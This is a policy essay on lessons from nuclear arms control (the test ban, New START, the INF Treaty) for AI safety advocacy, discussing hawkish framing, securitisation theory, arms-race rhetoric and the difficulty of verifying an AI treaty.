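In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Senate to approve a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* describes him promising that the United States would maintain or even increase its military superiority. He warned senators that "perhaps the most serious risk of this treaty is the risk of euphoria." The military chiefs would support the treaty only if the United States ran a vigorous program of underground tests. The Senate approved it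 by 80 to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

President Obama made a more expensive bargain over New START, which he and President Medvedev of Russia signed in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Obama needed two thirds of the senators present to vote for it, which required Republican support. The Republicans' chief negotiator, Jon Kyl of Arizona, wanted more money for the nuclear arsenal first.

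In May 2010 the administration promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November it raised the $80 billion to about $85 billion, and in December Obama wrote to leading Republican senators to repeat his commitment. The Senate approved the treaty on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, so it needed at least seven Republican votes. Kyl voted against it, but 13 other Republicans voted for it. One of them, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, said the treaty left enough warheads to blow any attacker to kingdom come.

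This is good evidence that people who care mainly about national strength will sometimes vote for restraint, but it doesn't show that the money was decisive. Military commanders supported the treaty, and five Republican former secretaries of state had publicly urged the Senate to approve it. Those endorsements may have mattered just as much to nervous Republican senators.

The treaty limited both countries' arsenals for more than a decade, and inspectors visited bases until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The weapons programs continue. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over the following decade, including operating costs. Obama's promise accounts for only part of that, because the submarines and missiles were old and any president would have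 had to replace many of them or give them up. Congress also didn't provide all the money he requested for warhead work in 2012. But the bargain made it politically awkward for Democrats to question the new weapons, which will last much longer than the treaty did.

### Reagan and the hawk's advantage

If only hawks can make agreements with a rival, safety advocates might do well to sound like hawks. Ronald Reagan is the usual example of a hawk who made such an agreement. He had attacked SALT II, an earlier arms treaty that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 but never got through the Senate. In 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch. Some conservative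 activists compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, who had appeased Hitler, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

Reagan's reputation almost certainly helped in the Senate. But the Soviets invaded Afghanistan while senators were considering Carter's treaty, so comparing the two presidents exaggerates how much a hawk's reputation helps.

Hawkishness explains less about why Moscow agreed. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Soviets refused, and when the American missiles arrived in late 1983, they walked out of the talks. Admirers of Reagan say the missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and they may be right, since the Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. But the agreement also depended on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and he dropped his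 demand that Reagan first limit missile defenses. Reagan had also changed. He wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets seemed truly afraid of an attack and that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. By 1988 he was saying that the "evil empire" belonged to another era.

Conservatives trusted Reagan because of his decades of anticommunism, and as president he could make the deal himself. A safety nonprofit can't gain those advantages by using his rhetoric. Republican voters today seem similarly comfortable with Trump negotiating AI rules with China. Reagan's example suggests looking for a trusted hawk who wants an agreement, but it gives little reason to make voters more hostile to China first.

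The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. American officials also complained that the treaty didn't bind China. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* describes the American and Russian withdrawals as the last turning point in the disintegration of arms control.

### A shared danger or a rival

None of these treaties came close to abolishing nuclear weapons, although many people in 1945 thought that humanity's survival might require it. In securitisation theory, *macrosecuritisation* means treating something as a threat to a group larger than a state, such as all of humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often fail to act on such threats. His dissertation covers atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970 and AI since 2014, according to the abstract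 on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

Sears contrasts two stories that leaders can tell about the same technology. In *humanity securitisation*, the technology endangers everyone, so the great powers must control it together. In *national securitisation*, the danger is that an enemy will have it, so the nation must have it too. He found that when the second story prevails, fear of the enemy outweighs fear of the technology. An advocate can use this distinction to check individual sentences. For example, "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence" describes a shared danger, while "China must not get superintelligence first" presents a rival as the danger.

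Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to ask why nuclear weapons still exist. He summarizes his answer in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Leading scientists wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defenses around the bomb and it was hard to give up. Most people also think that nuclear weapons prevent major wars but would make one far worse if deterrence ever failed. Since the chance of failure in any one year may be low, each generation has a reason to leave the problem to the next.

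Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path. He borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times as much money, but the top one kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung that is, so climbing one more is always tempting. Timing therefore matters for advocates, because it should be easier to win agreement about the danger before economies and armies depend on the technology.

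The history is less encouraging about how much words can do. Bernard Baruch plainly named a shared danger when he presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in 1946, telling delegates that they had to choose between the quick and the dead. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and, according to a RAND study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Sears's own explanation also includes the distribution of power, the interests of domestic groups and the beliefs of leaders. Talk of an enemy may prevail over talk of shared danger mostly because the enemy is real.

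Still, the distinction appears in how people talk about AI now. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 statements by governments, technical organizations and the media, found one style that emphasizes specific adversaries and justifies extraordinary measures, and another that describes risks and recommends prevention through ordinary regulation. The sample is small, and the analysis doesn't show that either style changed a policy. But it does suggest that advocates can argue for ordinary safety rules without invoking an enemy.

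### What security scholars say about AI

In "Beyond the AI Arms Race", a 2018 article in Foreign Affairs, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned against treating AI as a contest in which one country's gain must be the other's loss. They argued that American and Chinese researchers, investors and companies depended on one another, and that a race could tempt both countries to neglect safety. Export controls have since weakened many of those connections.

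In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms race framing "both wrong and counterproductive." They argued that AI is a collection of methods for doing everything from recognizing objects in images to composing symphonies, so it isn't clear what winning would mean. They also expected AI to improve military systems only incrementally for the foreseeable future, a forecast that looks too cautious after Mythos. The article only partly supports critics of safety advocates, because Pascal and Hwang considered American leadership in AI "imperative", though they thought a leader's job included shaping rules and keeping competition with China from turning into war. They recommended official talks on AI in nuclear command systems, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

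Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. She thinks the comparison is valuable even where it fails, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

One of the lessons she reports weakens the case that an American lead would get China to negotiate. The RAND study argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the two superpowers could each destroy the other. The first limits on their long-range missiles, in 1972, also came after the Soviets had caught up. The INF Treaty is better evidence for bargaining from strength, but even then neither side could have won a nuclear war.

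During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues take this as a precedent for sharing solutions to the alignment problem. But Ding, in a 2024 study that Hatz describes, found that complex safety technologies are much harder to share, because engineers have to work together closely and each side risks exposing secrets. A general idea for aligning AI might be as easy to share as the idea behind permissive action links, but helping a rival apply it to its best model could mean learning how that model works.

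### Where the comparison fails

Satellites ended the missile gap within about a year because analysts could look for launchers in photographs. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A satellite can photograph a data center, but the photograph can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. A false alarm about Chinese AI could therefore last much longer than the missile gap did. An AI treaty would also be harder to verify than New START, whose inspectors could count warheads on a missile.

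Missile makers sold their products to the government, which decided how many to buy and whether to use them. AI companies decide for themselves what to build, sell it to the public and know more about it than any official. A company can therefore talk about a race with a rival country to avoid regulation of its own product, a use that such talk didn't have in 1960. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear weapons and emerging technologies programme* lists a 2026 commentary in which Oliver Meier compares AI with the Manhattan Project and argues that the companies can't be relied on to govern the risks. One advantage of private control is that a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

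The most important difference is that AI could destroy whoever wins. Accidents aside, American missiles in their silos endangered the Soviets, not Americans. If Kennedy was wrong about the missile gap, the United States wasted money and gave the Soviets a reason to build more. A president who is wrong about an AI gap might drop the precautions that keep an American system under control.

This also makes it riskier to present restraint as strength. New START limited the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads, however much Congress spent on new missiles. A safety group that accepts faster data-center construction in return for a testing rule has no such limit, and companies can use the extra computing power to build the systems the group worries about.
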